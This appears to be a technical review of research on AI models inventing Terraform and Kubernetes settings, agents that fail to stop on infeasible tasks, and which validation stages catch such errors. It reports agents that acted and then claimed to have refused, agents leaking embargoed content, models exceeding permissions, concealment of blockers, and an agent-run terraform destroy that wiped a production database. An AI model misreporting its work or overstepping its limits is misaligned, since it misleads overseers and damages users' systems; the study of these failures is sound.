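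The study also differs from ordinary Terraform work because the user supplies the false name and the model only has to go along with it. An engineer usually describes a goal and leaves the names to the model, as Confluent's customer did. A model that is good at flagging false names in a user's request could still be bad at flagging the ones it makes up.

### How the wording changes the answer

Dasu and colleagues phrased their requests in ten ways. Models fabricated in 64% of answers when asked for an example for internal documentation, and in 63% when the request was part of modernising a service. The rate was 43% when the user claimed to be learning the language and 44% for a casual "quick question". Requests that applied pressure fell between these, at 52% with a deadline and 56% from a technical lead. Models seem to fabricate more often when a request presents the work as already decided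 than when it asks an open question.

Each request appeared in only one of the ten phrasings, so some phrasings may have received harder requests by chance. Adjusting for the subcategories does not change the order of the phrasings. The estimated gap between the documentation requests and the two kinds of question is about 21 points, but the true gap could be anywhere from 8 to 34 points. If the effect is real, it matters for infrastructure, where requests often come from tickets that a team has already approved.

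The choice of request explained 34% of the variation in outcomes, while the choice of model explained 15%. At least 16 of the 17 models fabricated an answer to 33 of the requests, most of which involved fictional packages. Asking a second model would seldom have helped with those requests.

All 17 models are open-weight, so the results may not hold for the closed models that many engineers use. The models also had no tools, so they could not look up a package in a registry before answering. None of the requests concerned infrastructure code. The percentages therefore do not show how often a current coding assistant would invent a Terraform argument, though the differences between types of request may still apply.

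### Agents that should have stopped

The other two studies tested agents, models that can call tools and act on the results. An infrastructure agent might search the documentation, edit files and run `terraform plan` by itself. It has more chances than a chat assistant to detect that a task can't be done, but it can also do more damage if it continues anyway.

In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) made feasible tasks infeasible by removing tools. They started with 2,327 tasks from four existing benchmarks, each with a fixed set of tools. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 first attempted the tasks with all the tools available. If a tool appeared in all the successful runs on a task, the researchers treated it as critical and removed it. This gave them 1,036 infeasible tasks. Two annotators checked a sample of 283 and confirmed that 94.7% were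 infeasible.

Nine models then had to judge whether each task was feasible before starting, and to reply with the word STOP if a necessary tool was missing. The false continue rate is the share of infeasible tasks on which a model carries on:

false continue rate = infeasible tasks continued / all infeasible tasks

GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of failing to stop, 23.5%, followed closely by the open-weight GPT-OSS-120B at 24.3%. The small model Qwen3.5-9B had the highest, 73.9%. The rates could be higher in everyday use, because few engineers begin a request by telling the model to check whether it is possible. On the other hand, the test may have been too strict, because it counted it as a failure when a model named other services the user could try instead of writing STOP. An engineer might have found such a reply quite useful.

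Models also used more tokens when they missed the problem. GPT-5.5 averaged about 1,300 tokens when it stopped correctly and about 6,000 when it carried on. Across the nine models, carrying on took between 2.3 and 5.0 times as many tokens. A few thousand tokens cost very little at current prices, so the larger expense is likely to be the time someone spends waiting for the result and trying to use it.

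Cheng and colleagues also report that the models correctly completed hundreds of the infeasible tasks, and suspect that the models remembered the answers from public benchmarks, but these counts can't be right as described. For each of the nine models, the number of correct completions equals the number of tasks on which it failed to stop (223 for GPT-5.5). That would mean every continued run succeeded, yet the researchers also count the tokens used in failed runs. The list of correct completions probably repeats the number of tasks on which each model failed to stop, so the number of remembered answers is unknown.

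Splitting the work between two models helped a great deal. Qwen3.5-122B carried on with 57.8% of the infeasible tasks when it worked alone. When it planned the work and GPT-OSS-120B executed the plan, the pair carried on with 2.6%. Changing the planner had much more effect than changing the executor. The researchers think this is because a planner has to list the capabilities a task needs before any tool is called, so a missing capability shows up earlier. Again, larger models were not always better. Larger Qwen models stopped more reliably than smaller ones, but the largest Llama 3.1 model did worse than the medium-sized one.

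All of these tasks come with a complete list of tools, so a careful model can work out from the prompt that something is missing. Infrastructure agents often have a command line and internet access, so a missing tool does not prove that the task is infeasible, because the agent may find another way.

In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of reasons to stop. Their benchmark has 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and either refuse the other or ask a question about it. The two tasks differ in a single detail of the instruction, the environment or the tools.

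The benchmark covers eight scenarios. In five of them, an agent can see the problem before it does anything:

- a required piece of information is missing
- the instruction is ambiguous
- two requirements conflict
- the stakes are too high to go ahead without confirmation
- the available tools are not sufficient

In the other three, the problem appears only during the work, when a tool fails, two sources contradict each other or a new risk emerges.

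The main score is paired accuracy, the share of pairs in which the agent gets both tasks right. An agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero. Of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 59.5% and Claude Opus 4.7 second with 59.4%. The average was 45.7%. Models got 80.6% of the tasks right when they should act, but 59.1% when they should hold back.

Insufficient tools was the easiest scenario, with an average paired accuracy of 67%. Conflicting requirements was among the hardest, with 33%. There, the models correctly carried out about 90% of the consistent tasks but recognised only 41% of the contradictory ones. This suggests that models will often miss the problem when a request combines two valid features that exclude each other, such as `count` and `for_each` on one resource. Terraform catches that particular conflict, but it cannot catch a conflict between the user's prompt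 and the file the model wrote.

Models that did well on tasks they should carry out did not necessarily hold back on those they should not. Gemini 3 Flash acted correctly on 91.7% of the first kind but held back on only 43.6% of the second. Claude Opus 4.7 was the only model that did better at holding back (79.0%) than at acting (76.5%). Its caution may have kept it from completing some tasks that it should have completed. Dasu and colleagues saw little of this trade-off in their controls.

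### Noticing a problem and acting on it

Hedged compliance is odd because the model writes that something probably doesn't exist and then uses it. The warning shows that ignorance isn't the only problem.

CodeLlama 7B and CodeGemma 7B, the two models with the most fabrications, hedged only 4% of them, while the three models with the fewest hedged 29%. Dasu and colleagues take this to mean that a model first learns to notice that something is wrong with a request, and only later learns to refuse because of it.

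The evidence for two stages is thin. The researchers compared different models and did not follow any model through its training, and the correlation between hedging and fewer fabrications just misses the usual threshold for significance. The increase in hedged compliance is also smaller as a share of all answers to the 270 requests, rising from between 3 and 4% in the two weakest models to about 8% in the three best, while refusals rise from 4% to 58%. The better models therefore differ from the weakest mainly in how often they refuse, and hedging remains uncommon in both groups.

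The warnings also seem to be scarcer for invented packages, where an infrastructure engineer would need them most, than for impossible algorithms. More than half of the hedged answers consisted of real code with a false claim about what it does, a pattern that is typical of fabrications on theoretical requests and rare among those on nonexistent names.

The agent tests provide better evidence that a model can notice a problem and still proceed. In the three scenarios where the problem appears during the work, Liu and colleagues found that 74% of the failing agents had received the relevant information from a tool and went ahead anyway. This does not prove that the agents noticed the information, but in one run GPT-5.4 repeated a label that marked a document as confidential and under embargo, and then wrote out the protected content. Seven models cancelled a flight before they pointed out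 that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

The researchers divided the agents' behaviour on tasks they should have declined into four groups. In 59.9% of runs the agent held back and said so. In 19.7% it neither held back nor objected. In 17.8% it took no critical action but didn't explain that anything was wrong, leaving the user to find out why nothing happened. In 2.6% it took the action and then claimed to have refused, and an engineer who believed that claim would have no reason to check what the agent had changed.

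A model may go ahead with something it has just called doubtful because training rewards complete solutions, so that code with a warning scores at least as well as a warning alone. Alternatively, some caveats might be only a habit of style that the model would add to a sound answer too. The study of the 270 requests provides no way to distinguish between these explanations, because its graders recorded hedging only in fabricated answers.

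Dasu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, a tool that holds back code whenever the model's own text casts doubt on it. This would catch about a fifth of the fabrications, but it would also block good answers if models hedge everywhere rather than mainly when something is wrong. They also suggest asking whether a task is feasible before asking for the code, and the good results of the separate planners give this some support.

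### A serverless cluster with three broker nodes

IaC-Eval does contain at least one infeasible request. Prompt 210 asks for a serverless MSK cluster in the region us-east-1 and specifies "3 broker nodes". MSK is Amazon's managed version of Kafka. This is the Kafka task in which GPT-4o kept the broker count and dropped the serverless requirement.

Amazon offers two types of MSK cluster, provisioned and serverless. The customer chooses the number of brokers, their size and their storage for a provisioned cluster, as AWS explains in a blog post. The service provisions and scales the capacity of a serverless cluster itself, according to AWS's *What is MSK Serverless?*. The same page lists Northern Virginia (us-east-1) among the available regions, so the region in the prompt is valid.

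The decisive source is AWS's *Clusters*, the reference for the interface that Terraform ultimately has to call. A request to create a cluster can contain a `provisioned` section or a `serverless` section. The field `numberOfBrokerNodes` exists only in the provisioned section. The serverless section accepts network settings and a method of authentication, and nothing else. AWS's *CfnServerlessCluster* shows the same limit in the AWS CDK, where the only other parameters are a name and tags. No provider version can get round this, because Amazon's interface has no place for the number. A valid Terraform resource looks like this:

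```hcl
resource "aws_msk_serverless_cluster" "main" {
  cluster_name = "main"

  vpc_config {
    subnet_ids = [aws_subnet.a.id, aws_subnet.b.id]
  }

  client_authentication {
    sasl {
      iam {
        enabled = true
      }
    }
  }

  # number_of_broker_nodes = 3    valid only in aws_msk_cluster
}
```

Nekrasov and colleagues call `aws_msk_serverless_cluster` the correct resource type for this prompt. The intent check can't also insist on three brokers, since no serverless configuration would pass. Its treatment of the possible answers follows from this:

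| Answer to prompt 210 | Does the user learn of the conflict? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Serverless cluster, broker count left out without comment | No | Correct |
| Serverless cluster, with a note that the count cannot be set | Yes | Correct |
| Serverless cluster with an invented argument for the count | No | Fails technical validation |
| Ordinary cluster with three brokers | Only if the model adds a note | Fails the intent check |
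| A question to the user and no code | Yes | Counts as wrong |

The benchmark scores only the code, so the note in the second row doesn't count. A model gets full marks if it drops the three brokers without telling the user, but none if it asks which requirement matters more. Under the rules of Dasu and colleagues, dropping the brokers without saying so would be a task substitution and therefore a fabrication.

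Only the user can say which answer is right. Someone who copied "3 broker nodes" from a tutorial will be happy with the serverless cluster, but a user who needs control over the brokers, perhaps to predict the bill, wants the provisioned cluster that GPT-4o wrote. One prompt out of 458 hardly affects a model's score, but if a developer used the same grading in training, the model would learn that mentioning a conflict is never rewarded.

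*Interactive Clarification for Cloud Infrastructure-as-Code Synthesis* (2026) describes a benchmark that comes closer to real work by letting the model ask questions. Its 300 tasks come from IaC-Eval, and a language model rewrote them as vaguer requests that several designs could satisfy. The model under test can find out which design is wanted by asking yes-or-no questions of a simulated user, who answers according to the reference configuration. The researchers repaired the reference configurations and discarded those they could not validate, so every task has a working solution and the model never has to say that a request cannot be met.

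### How OpenAI tests its newer models

None of the three studies of infeasible requests included the GPT-6 models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026), a report on the model's safety tests, touches on the same question in a section on avoiding deceptive interactions with users. The section covers deception in coding and a test with a broken search tool, an obstacle that can make a feasible task infeasible.

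OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra describes another test, of whether models exceed their permissions when given difficult or impossible tasks. Without the safeguards of the released product, GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded the permitted scope in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is a large improvement, but the test does not measure whether a model says that a task is impossible. An agent can stay within its permissions and still return a made-up result.

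OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card*, published on 17 November 2026, has a section titled "Blocker Deception", which is presumably about agents that conceal what stopped their work.

Concealing an obstacle is harder to excuse than accepting an invented package name. A model may have no way to tell that `dotenv-vault-lite` doesn't exist, but an agent that tries and fails to open a file receives an error message. In infrastructure work, an agent might find that the file with a company's network addresses is missing, make up plausible addresses and report the job as done. Terraform would accept the addresses if they were in the right format.

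## Which checks catch an impossible configuration, and when

Because models often give no warning, engineers mostly learn from an error message that a configuration cannot work. How soon they see one depends on the mistake. Terraform reports an invented argument within seconds but cannot report an exhausted quota until somebody tries to create the resource. Some settings that do nothing never cause an error.

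### One faulty configuration, from parsing to a running server

An AI tool might write the following for a small web server:

```hcl
variable "env" {
  default = "test"
}

terraform {
  backend "s3" {
    bucket = "acme-state"
    key    = "${var.env}/web.tfstate"    # fails at init
    region = "eu-west-1"
  }
}

data "aws_ami" "base" {
  owners      = ["self"]
  most_recent = true
  name_regex  = "^acme-base-"            # fails at plan if no image matches
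}

resource "aws_security_group" "web" {    # no rules, so no visitors
  name   = "web"
  vpc_id = "vpc-0123456789abcdef0"
}

resource "aws_instance" "web" {
  ami                    = data.aws_ami.base.id
  instance_type          = "t3.micro"
  subnet_id              = "subnet-0123456789abcdef0"
  vpc_security_group_ids = [aws_security_group.web.id]
  iam_instance_profile   = "web-server"  # fails at apply without iam:PassRole
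  automatic_restart      = true          # fails at validate
}
```

Every Terraform command begins by parsing the files, so a missing brace would show up in under a second. Vargas and colleagues put parsing failures in a separate category because such a failure shows that the model cannot write the language, whereas a rejected argument may only reflect old training data.

`terraform init` stops at the variable in the backend block. Once the engineer replaces it with a fixed value, `init` downloads the AWS provider, which contains the schema. `terraform validate` needs that schema, so it cannot run earlier. For automatic checks, HashiCorp's *terraform validate command* recommends `terraform init -backend=false`, which does not need access to the shared storage.

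`validate` then rejects `automatic_restart`, which is an argument in Google's Terraform provider but not in Amazon's. Amazon's nearest equivalent, `auto_recovery` in the `maintenance_options` block, is on by default, so the engineer can delete the line.

During `terraform plan`, the provider searches the company's account for a disk image whose name begins with "acme-base-" and stops if there is none. If it finds one, the plan succeeds and `terraform apply` creates the security group, Amazon's term for a set of firewall rules. Amazon then refuses to create the server because the engineer's account lacks `iam:PassRole`, the permission to attach a role to the server. After a colleague grants the permission, a second `apply` succeeds, but the website still doesn't load because the security group has no rule that lets traffic in.

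Each of these errors hid the ones after it. `validate` lists all the schema errors it finds at once, but fixing them doesn't show an engineer whether the permissions are right. The waiting times below are rough estimates for a modest-sized configuration.

| Stage | Information that Terraform uses | Catches | Misses | Typical wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The text of the files | Missing braces and quotation marks | Every wrong name | Under a second |
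| `init` | The provider registry and the backend block | Providers and modules that do not exist, variables in a backend | Wrong arguments | Seconds to a minute |
| `validate` | The provider schema | Unsupported arguments, blocks and resource types, missing required arguments, references to undeclared resources | Everything outside the files | Seconds |
| `plan` | Values of variables, the state, and whatever the provider can read from the platform | Failed lookups, bad credentials, unwanted deletions if somebody reads the plan | Most quotas and permissions | Seconds to several minutes |
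| `apply` | The platform's response to each request | Quotas, missing permissions, functions that a region lacks | Settings without effect, missing routes and rules | Minutes, sometimes an hour |
| Running service | None (people and tests have to look) | Unreachable servers, settings without effect | Whatever nobody tests | Minutes to months |

Plans become slower as the infrastructure grows because Terraform queries the platform about the objects it already manages. Okta, which sells login services, warns its Terraform users that these queries can exceed its request limit. Okta suggests saving the plan and applying the saved copy, so that Terraform makes the queries only once.

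### Terraform does reject invented arguments

Twingate, which sells remote access to private networks, removed the argument `group_ids` from its Terraform provider in version 1.0.0. Twingate's *Terraform Error* shows that if a customer still uses it, `terraform validate` reports an "Unsupported argument" error with the file and line number. An invented argument would produce the same error. The message doesn't include the replacement for `group_ids`, a block called `access`. With the `-json` option, `validate` prints its errors in a format that other programs can read, which is useful for an AI tool that has to correct its own code.

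`terraform plan` generally catches a provider attribute that does not exist. According to HashiCorp, planning includes an implied validation check, so a configuration that fails `validate` also fails `plan`. HashiCorp's *Resolving Unsupported Attributes Errors in Terraform Configurations* likewise describes unsupported attributes as errors that prevent deployment, but adds that the configuration may not be at fault, since a state file from another provider version can also cause such an error. Massow (2026), in the trade piece *AI-Generated Terraform Code*, writes that `plan` ignores nonexistent attributes, which is generally wrong.

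There are two exceptions, however. One concerns values with an object type, which module authors use to group several settings into a single input:

```hcl
# in the module
variable "bucket" {
  type = object({
    name       = string
    versioning = optional(bool, false)
  })
}

# in the engineer's own file
module "reports" {
  source = "./bucket"
  bucket = {
    name      = "acme-reports"
    versioned = true      # discarded, versioning stays off
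  }
}
```

The module expects `versioning`, which keeps old copies of changed files. HashiCorp's *Type Constraints* explains that Terraform discards unknown keys when it converts a value to the declared type, so it drops `versioned` and leaves `versioning` at its default of `false`. The engineer gets no error and may discover the mistake only after somebody has overwritten a report. If the model had invented a separate input next to `bucket`, Terraform would have rejected it.

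The same thing can happen inside a resource if the provider's developer defines a group of settings as a nested attribute instead of a nested block. In the forum thread *Undefined fields in SingleNestedAttribute do not receive an error*, a developer wanted users to see an error when they wrote an undefined field there. Another member explained that a provider cannot do this because Terraform filters out unknown fields before the provider receives them. The thread links to an open request for Terraform to reject such fields or at least warn about them.

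Engineers can tell a nested attribute (`settings = { ... }`) from a block (`settings { ... }`) by its equals sign. Terraform checks every name in a block, but not every name in a nested attribute. Amazon's Cloud Control provider uses nested attributes throughout. This is a problem because HashiCorp's speakers found that models invented elements for that provider even with the schema in the prompt.

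Massow recommends policy tools such as Open Policy Agent, but they help with discarded settings only if the company has a rule about the result, such as one requiring every bucket to keep old versions. A general search of the plan for unknown names would find nothing, because the discarded key is no longer there.

### Limits that appear only at apply

A valid configuration may still specify something that the platform will not supply to that customer, in that region, at that time. According to Firefly's *terraform validate*, `validate` does not check permissions, quotas or whether resources exist, among other things, and these problems show up only in `plan` or `apply`. Engineers usually discover quota and permission problems only at `apply`, because planning a new resource mostly requires reading, not creating.

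*troubleshooting terraform in production* describes a server whose subnet belongs to a different network. Terraform accepts the subnet's identifier because it has the right form, and only Amazon can detect the mismatch. The same source calls missing permissions the most frustrating failures at this stage, because they may affect only certain resource types. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* points out that a template naming an outdated machine image also passes every syntax check, then fails when Amazon tries to start the server.

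`validate` cannot detect a region that does not exist, according to MindMesh Academy's study guide *terraform validate*. A misspelled region normally causes an error during `plan`, when the AWS provider first has to connect. If the region exists but lacks the requested type of server, the error appears during `apply`.

In *403 error ONLY from apply*, Dady (2021) reported a case with Opsgenie, a service that alerts staff to outages. `plan` succeeded, but `apply` returned error 403, the code for a forbidden request, although Dady had checked that the key had all privileges. Errors like this are hard to interpret because a model may have proposed something the platform never allows, or the engineer may lack a permission or a more expensive subscription.

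*Understanding What “Terraform Apply Failed” Usually Means* notes that a failed `apply` can also leave some resources created and others not. It advises against deleting resources at random, because Terraform's state records what it created.

### Settings that Kubernetes accepts and ignores

Suppose an engineer wants a service in a Kubernetes cluster on AWS to be reachable only from inside the company, and a model writes this manifest:

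```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Service
metadata:
  name: web
  annotations:
    service.beta.kubernetes.io/aws-load-balancer-private: "true"  # no effect
spec:
  type: LoadBalancer
  visibility: private                                             # unknown field
  selector:
    app: web
  ports:
    - port: 80
```

Both `visibility` and the annotation are inventions. The usual command-line tool, `kubectl`, sends the manifest to the cluster's API server, which always checks that known fields have values of the right type and that no required field is missing. How the server treats an unknown field depends on a validation level that the sender can choose, according to the Kubernetes documentation:

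| Level | Effect on an unknown field | Default for |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | The server drops the field and gives no sign of it | None |
| Warn | The server drops the field and returns a warning | Requests that set no level |
| Strict | The server rejects the whole request and lists the unknown fields | `kubectl` |

An engineer who uses `kubectl` therefore gets an error about `visibility`. But controllers, the programs that automatically manage objects in a cluster, use the Warn level by default, according to a Kubernetes blog post (2023). If a controller submits the manifest, the server drops the field and the warning may end up in a log that nobody reads. Some Kubernetes extensions tell the server to keep unknown fields, in which case even the Strict level does not catch them.

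A manifest with several mistakes can take more than one attempt to fix. If it has both an unknown field and a known field with a value of the wrong type, the server reports only the type error, whatever the validation level, and the engineer learns about the unknown field on the next try.

No level catches the invented annotation. Annotations are free-form notes attached to an object, which other programs may read. According to Kubernetes' *Annotations*, Kubernetes restricts the key's length and characters and the annotations' total size, and requires values to be text. It has no list of valid keys, since anybody may write a program that reads a new one. The program that creates the load balancer looks for the real annotation, which ends in `-internal`. When it doesn't find it, it uses its default, which may be a public address. Massow is right that with this kind of error, the configuration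 appears to work but the protection the developer wanted never takes effect.

### Unused values in Helm

Helm is a package manager for Kubernetes. Its packages, called charts, contain templates for manifests, which Helm fills in with values the user supplies. The chart's author chooses the names of the values, and according to its documentation, Helm "does not require or dictate parameters". A value that no template refers to has no effect. Kubernetes cannot catch the mistake either, because Helm sends it only the finished manifests, which don't contain the unused value.

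Helm chart authors can add a `values.schema.json` file that describes the permitted values. Helm then checks the values during `helm install`, `upgrade`, `lint` and `template`, unless the user switches the check off. The file is optional, and many mistakes get past it because the schema format allows unknown keys by default.

Helm can accept a misspelled setting even when a chart has a schema, as it did with the chart for Camunda, a program that automates business processes. *Ensure non-leaf YAML objects only contain known parameters*, an issue by leiicamundi, gives an example that sets `urll` instead of `url` for the login server's address. Helm accepted the value without a warning and produced manifests as if nobody had set an address. The proposed remedy is to add `"additionalProperties": false` to each group of settings, which makes Helm reject unknown keys.

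Even that line has not always worked the same way. A security fix in Helm 3.18.5 made Helm enforce it much more strictly, and Replicated, which helps companies distribute software to customers, warned that some charts might now fail to deploy. A made-up value could therefore go unnoticed in a file for years and then cause an error after a Helm update.

Trial runs do not always reveal these errors. In *Helm4 upgrade with dry-run and server-side enabled doesn't catch errors* (2025), a user put a container's memory limits one level too high in a manifest, much as GPT-4o apparently did with `set_identifier`. Helm 4.0.0 reported no problem in a trial run against the server, but the installation failed with "field not declared in schema". A `kubectl` trial run of the same manifest caught the error.

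An engineer can check whether a Helm value does anything by running `helm template` with and without it and comparing the outputs. If they are identical, no template uses the value. This comparison doesn't work for an invented load balancer annotation, because the annotation will appear in the manifest as written. The engineer has to look at the load balancer itself.

### Why valid files may still lack routes, rules or permissions

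Thakur's *Shift Left, Then Stack Deep* describes an AI tool whose Terraform passed `validate` but produced infrastructure that did not work. Route tables had no routes, security groups had no rules, and roles had no permissions. Container definitions referred to log groups that did not exist.

`validate` misses such gaps because a provider schema describes each resource type separately. In Amazon's provider, a route is a separate resource from its route table. The schema requires every route to refer to a route table, but it doesn't require a route table to have any routes. An empty table is valid, and an engineer may want to create one now and fill it later. The same applies to roles and the policies attached to them.

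Thakur's tool planned which resources to create before writing the code. A field such as `vpc_id` showed that a resource needed a network, but the schema did not show that a security group is useless without rules. Thakur first tried to repair the finished code, then moved the check earlier, so that a model reviews the list of resources for missing companions before any code is written. Adding an entry to a list is easier than inserting a block into several connected files. Thakur is developing a commercial product based on this approach and gives no figures for the improvement.

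These gaps are ordinary bugs, but they matter because an engineer may take a successful `validate`, or even a successful `apply`, as proof that the model's approach is possible.

### CloudFormation, the CDK, Pulumi and Bicep

Other tools have similar stages but may catch invented names earlier or later. With the AWS CDK and Pulumi, the timing depends partly on the programming language. In TypeScript, the editor underlines an unknown property as the engineer types, which is how the Pulumi user noticed `integrationResponses`. In Python, the engineer may have to run the program to find the error. Pulumi also shows a preview comparable to Terraform's plan.

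CloudFormation has no local counterpart to `terraform validate`, so engineers usually install a separate program, `cfn-lint`, that checks the template against Amazon's schemas. Without it, they may not find an unsupported property until they submit the template to AWS. The compiler for Bicep, Microsoft's language for Azure, checks properties against its own lists of what each resource supports, but it often gives only a warning about an unknown property because those lists may be incomplete.

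None of these tools can detect a quota or an ineffective annotation from the files alone. *Reviewing Infrastructure as Code Changes* (Dale, 2026) therefore recommends checking the syntax and deploying to test resources, whichever tool a team uses. For example, a web service might deploy without an error and still be unreachable, which a short automatic test of the deployed service would show.

### Emulators and plans without a real account

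A cloud emulator such as LocalStack, which Nekrasov and colleagues used in place of AWS, lets an engineer run Terraform's `apply` against simulated services on their own computer. It can show that Terraform creates the resources in a workable order and that they refer to each other correctly. It costs little and cannot damage a live system.

But an emulator doesn't reproduce the company's quotas, its real permissions or Amazon's shortages of particular servers. It also only imitates each service, so it may accept an impossible configuration if it is more lenient than the original, or fail on a sound one if it lacks a function. An engineer can use an emulator for quick feedback, but needs a test account at the real provider to confirm that a request is possible.

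Researchers have also run `terraform plan` with made-up credentials. *TerraProbe* (2026) examined 96 attempts by Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model from 2025, to remove security problems from Terraform files. In 83.3% of cases the security scanner no longer reported the problem, but only 39.6% of the repaired files passed `plan`. Some of the failures may be due to the made-up credentials, since a valid file that looks something up in the account needs real ones. Even so, the scanner alone made the repairs look far better than they were, because a model can pass the scan with code that Terraform will not accept.

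### Willison's argument that invented names are the least dangerous mistakes

*Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes* (Willison, 2025), a March blog post, argues that the many developers who lose confidence in a model when it invents a function are worrying about the wrong kind of mistake. Anyone who runs the code gets an error at once and can fix it or return the error to the model. Ordinary prose has no such test, so a reader needs knowledge and patience to find invented facts. Willison considers mistakes that produce no error far more dangerous, particularly because generated code tends to look tidy and convincing. He therefore recommends that developers test everything by hand.

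Terraform can catch invented arguments earlier than most programming languages can. A Python program fails only when it reaches the line with the invented function, which may be in a rarely used branch. `terraform validate` checks every block in seconds, without running anything. It would catch `automatic_restart`, so an engineer who skips the check has little reason to complain about that error.

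The argument is weaker for errors that appear only at `apply`, because running the code then means changing real infrastructure. A database or a managed Kafka cluster can take a good part of an hour to create, and the customer may have to pay for it. A failed apply can also do damage. If an engineer changes the disk image of an existing server, Terraform by default deletes the old server and then creates a new one. If the model supplied an image identifier that doesn't exist, the deletion succeeds and the creation fails, leaving the company without a server. The plan would have shown the replacement, but not that it would fail.

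Settings that have no effect contradict the argument that running code exposes hallucinations. The annotation `aws-load-balancer-private` fits Willison's definition of a hallucination in code, a reference to something that doesn't exist, yet it never causes an error, however often the code is run. Willison's advice to test by hand still applies, but the engineer has to know what to test, such as whether the service can be opened from outside the company.

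Critics also object that a model given the error may only invent something else. This need not matter much on a feasible task, since the engineer or an agent can repeat the step until the code runs, and researchers have measured how often that works. On an infeasible task, however, no amount of repetition can satisfy the request. Asked for a serverless Kafka cluster with three brokers, a model could try one invented argument after another for the number of brokers. Terraform would reject each of them until the model dropped the number, and would then accept the configuration. The engineer may not notice that the requirement is missing.

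Users of less common tools often cannot tell whether a missing function is invented or whether they have the wrong version or lack a dependency, as one commenter points out in a discussion of Willison's post *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*. Terraform's "not expected here" error is ambiguous in much the same way.

Another commenter warns that an attacker could register a package name that models tend to invent and fill the package with malicious code. The developer would then get no error. Terraform users face a comparable risk with providers and modules, because `init` downloads them from a public registry and a provider is a program that runs on the engineer's machine. An attacker couldn't register `hashicorp/each`, since HashiCorp controls that part of the registry, but a publisher name that a model invents might be available.

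Krycho, in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*, accepts Willison's ranking but draws the opposite conclusion. Krycho argues that a model that gets something wrong that anyone could look up will surely get subtler things wrong too, so it is sensible for developers to lose confidence. GPT-4o's results on IaC-Eval support this, since more than a quarter of its valid scripts failed the intent check. They also support Willison's claim that the errors that remain after the code runs deserve the most attention. The two disagree mainly about how newcomers should feel when they first see an invented function.

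### How a valid command deleted a production database

Alexey Grigorev lost a database in 2026 in an incident that involved no invented element. He runs DataTalks.Club, an online course site, and wanted to move another website to the same AWS infrastructure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code advised against combining the two, but Grigorev did not want the cost and trouble of separate set-ups.

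Grigorev had changed computers, and the Terraform state was still on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing infrastructure and began to create everything again. Grigorev stopped the run halfway and asked the agent to remove the duplicates. Agunbiade (2026) writes in *Thinking of using AI with Terraform?* that during the clean-up, the agent unpacked an older archive whose state file described the real production systems. Tom's Hardware instead reports that Grigorev uploaded the state file. Grigorev then let the agent run `terraform destroy`, believing that it would delete only the duplicates.

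Terraform deleted the network, the servers, the automatic backups and the database, which held two and a half years of records. Amazon's support staff found a snapshot the customer could not see and restored the data in about a day.

Every check described above would have passed, because the files were valid and the command did what it was designed to do. The list Terraform produces before deleting resources would have included the production database, but somebody had to read it and recognise the name. Grigorev has since moved the state to shared storage, switched on deletion protection and stopped letting the agent run Terraform commands.

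## How often generated configurations work, and what documentation lookup and retries change

Researchers use the same checks to measure how often a model's configurations work. Early results were poor. Kon and colleagues reported that GPT-4 solved 19.36% of the IaC-Eval tasks with its first answer, compared with 86.6% of the problems in a well-known Python test. Newer models do much better, and they improve further when they can consult documentation and correct their own errors. The size of the improvement is hard to determine because the tests differ, several have defects, and nobody appears to have tested the newest models.

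### First answers, from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4

The choice of test can matter almost as much as the choice of model. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, solved 27.1% of the tasks in the version of IaC-Eval that Nekrasov and colleagues repaired, but 41.4% in the version that Jouini published in July 2026. Jouini's version has 186 of the 458 tasks, updated for version 6 of the AWS provider, with newly checked reference solutions. Jouini's prompt also told the model to reason before writing code. Any of these changes could account for the 14-point difference.

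GPT-5.4, from March 2026, scored 62.4% on the same 186 tasks. This is the best evidence of progress, because both models had the same prompts and checks. The gap is too large to be chance, with 95% confidence intervals of 35 to 49% for GPT-4o and 55 to 69% for GPT-5.4. Almost all of the gain came from writing valid Terraform more often. Of the configurations that got through planning, 81% passed the intent check for each model (77 of 95 for GPT-4o and 116 of 144 for GPT-5.4).

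Engineers often change an existing project instead of starting a new one. *SWE-InfraBench* (Tarasova, Balp-Straffon and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests models on 100 editing tasks for the AWS CDK. The researchers, who work at Amazon Web Services, removed a block of code from a project and asked the model to write it again from a description. The model could see the rest of the project, which averaged ten files and 30,000 characters. Unit tests then checked the CloudFormation template that the finished program generated, without deploying it.

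Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best of the 20 models, solving 34% of the tasks. It passed 53% of the individual tests, which means many of its failed solutions were partly right. All the models date from May 2025 or earlier. The paper appeared in June 2026, but Jiang, Czelej and colleagues (2025) had already presented the benchmark in slides from the NeurIPS conference.

The scores below also include two from *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*, whose 153 CloudFormation tasks count as solved only if Amazon can deploy the template.

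| Model | Released | Test | Solved by first answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2023 | IaC-Eval, original 458 tasks | 19.4% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | IaC-Eval, repaired 458 tasks | 27.1% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | IaC-Eval, updated 186 tasks | 41.4% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | CloudFormation, 153 deployments | 22.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | CloudFormation, 153 deployments | 26.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | CDK, 100 edits | 34% |
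| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | IaC-Eval, updated 186 tasks | 62.4% |

Vargas and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4, though only for validity and security. `terraform validate` accepted 85.3% of the model's 510 configurations, close to the 84.9% in Jouini's tests. `terraform plan` then accepted 73.1% of the valid ones, or 62% of the total. Both commands accepted 71% of the configurations from a model the researchers call Claude Opus 4, though the address they used to reach it suggests it was Opus 4.5.

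These planning figures make the models look worse than they are. Across all seven models in the study, 346 of the 413 failed plans stopped at a variable without a value:

```hcl
variable "bucket_name" {
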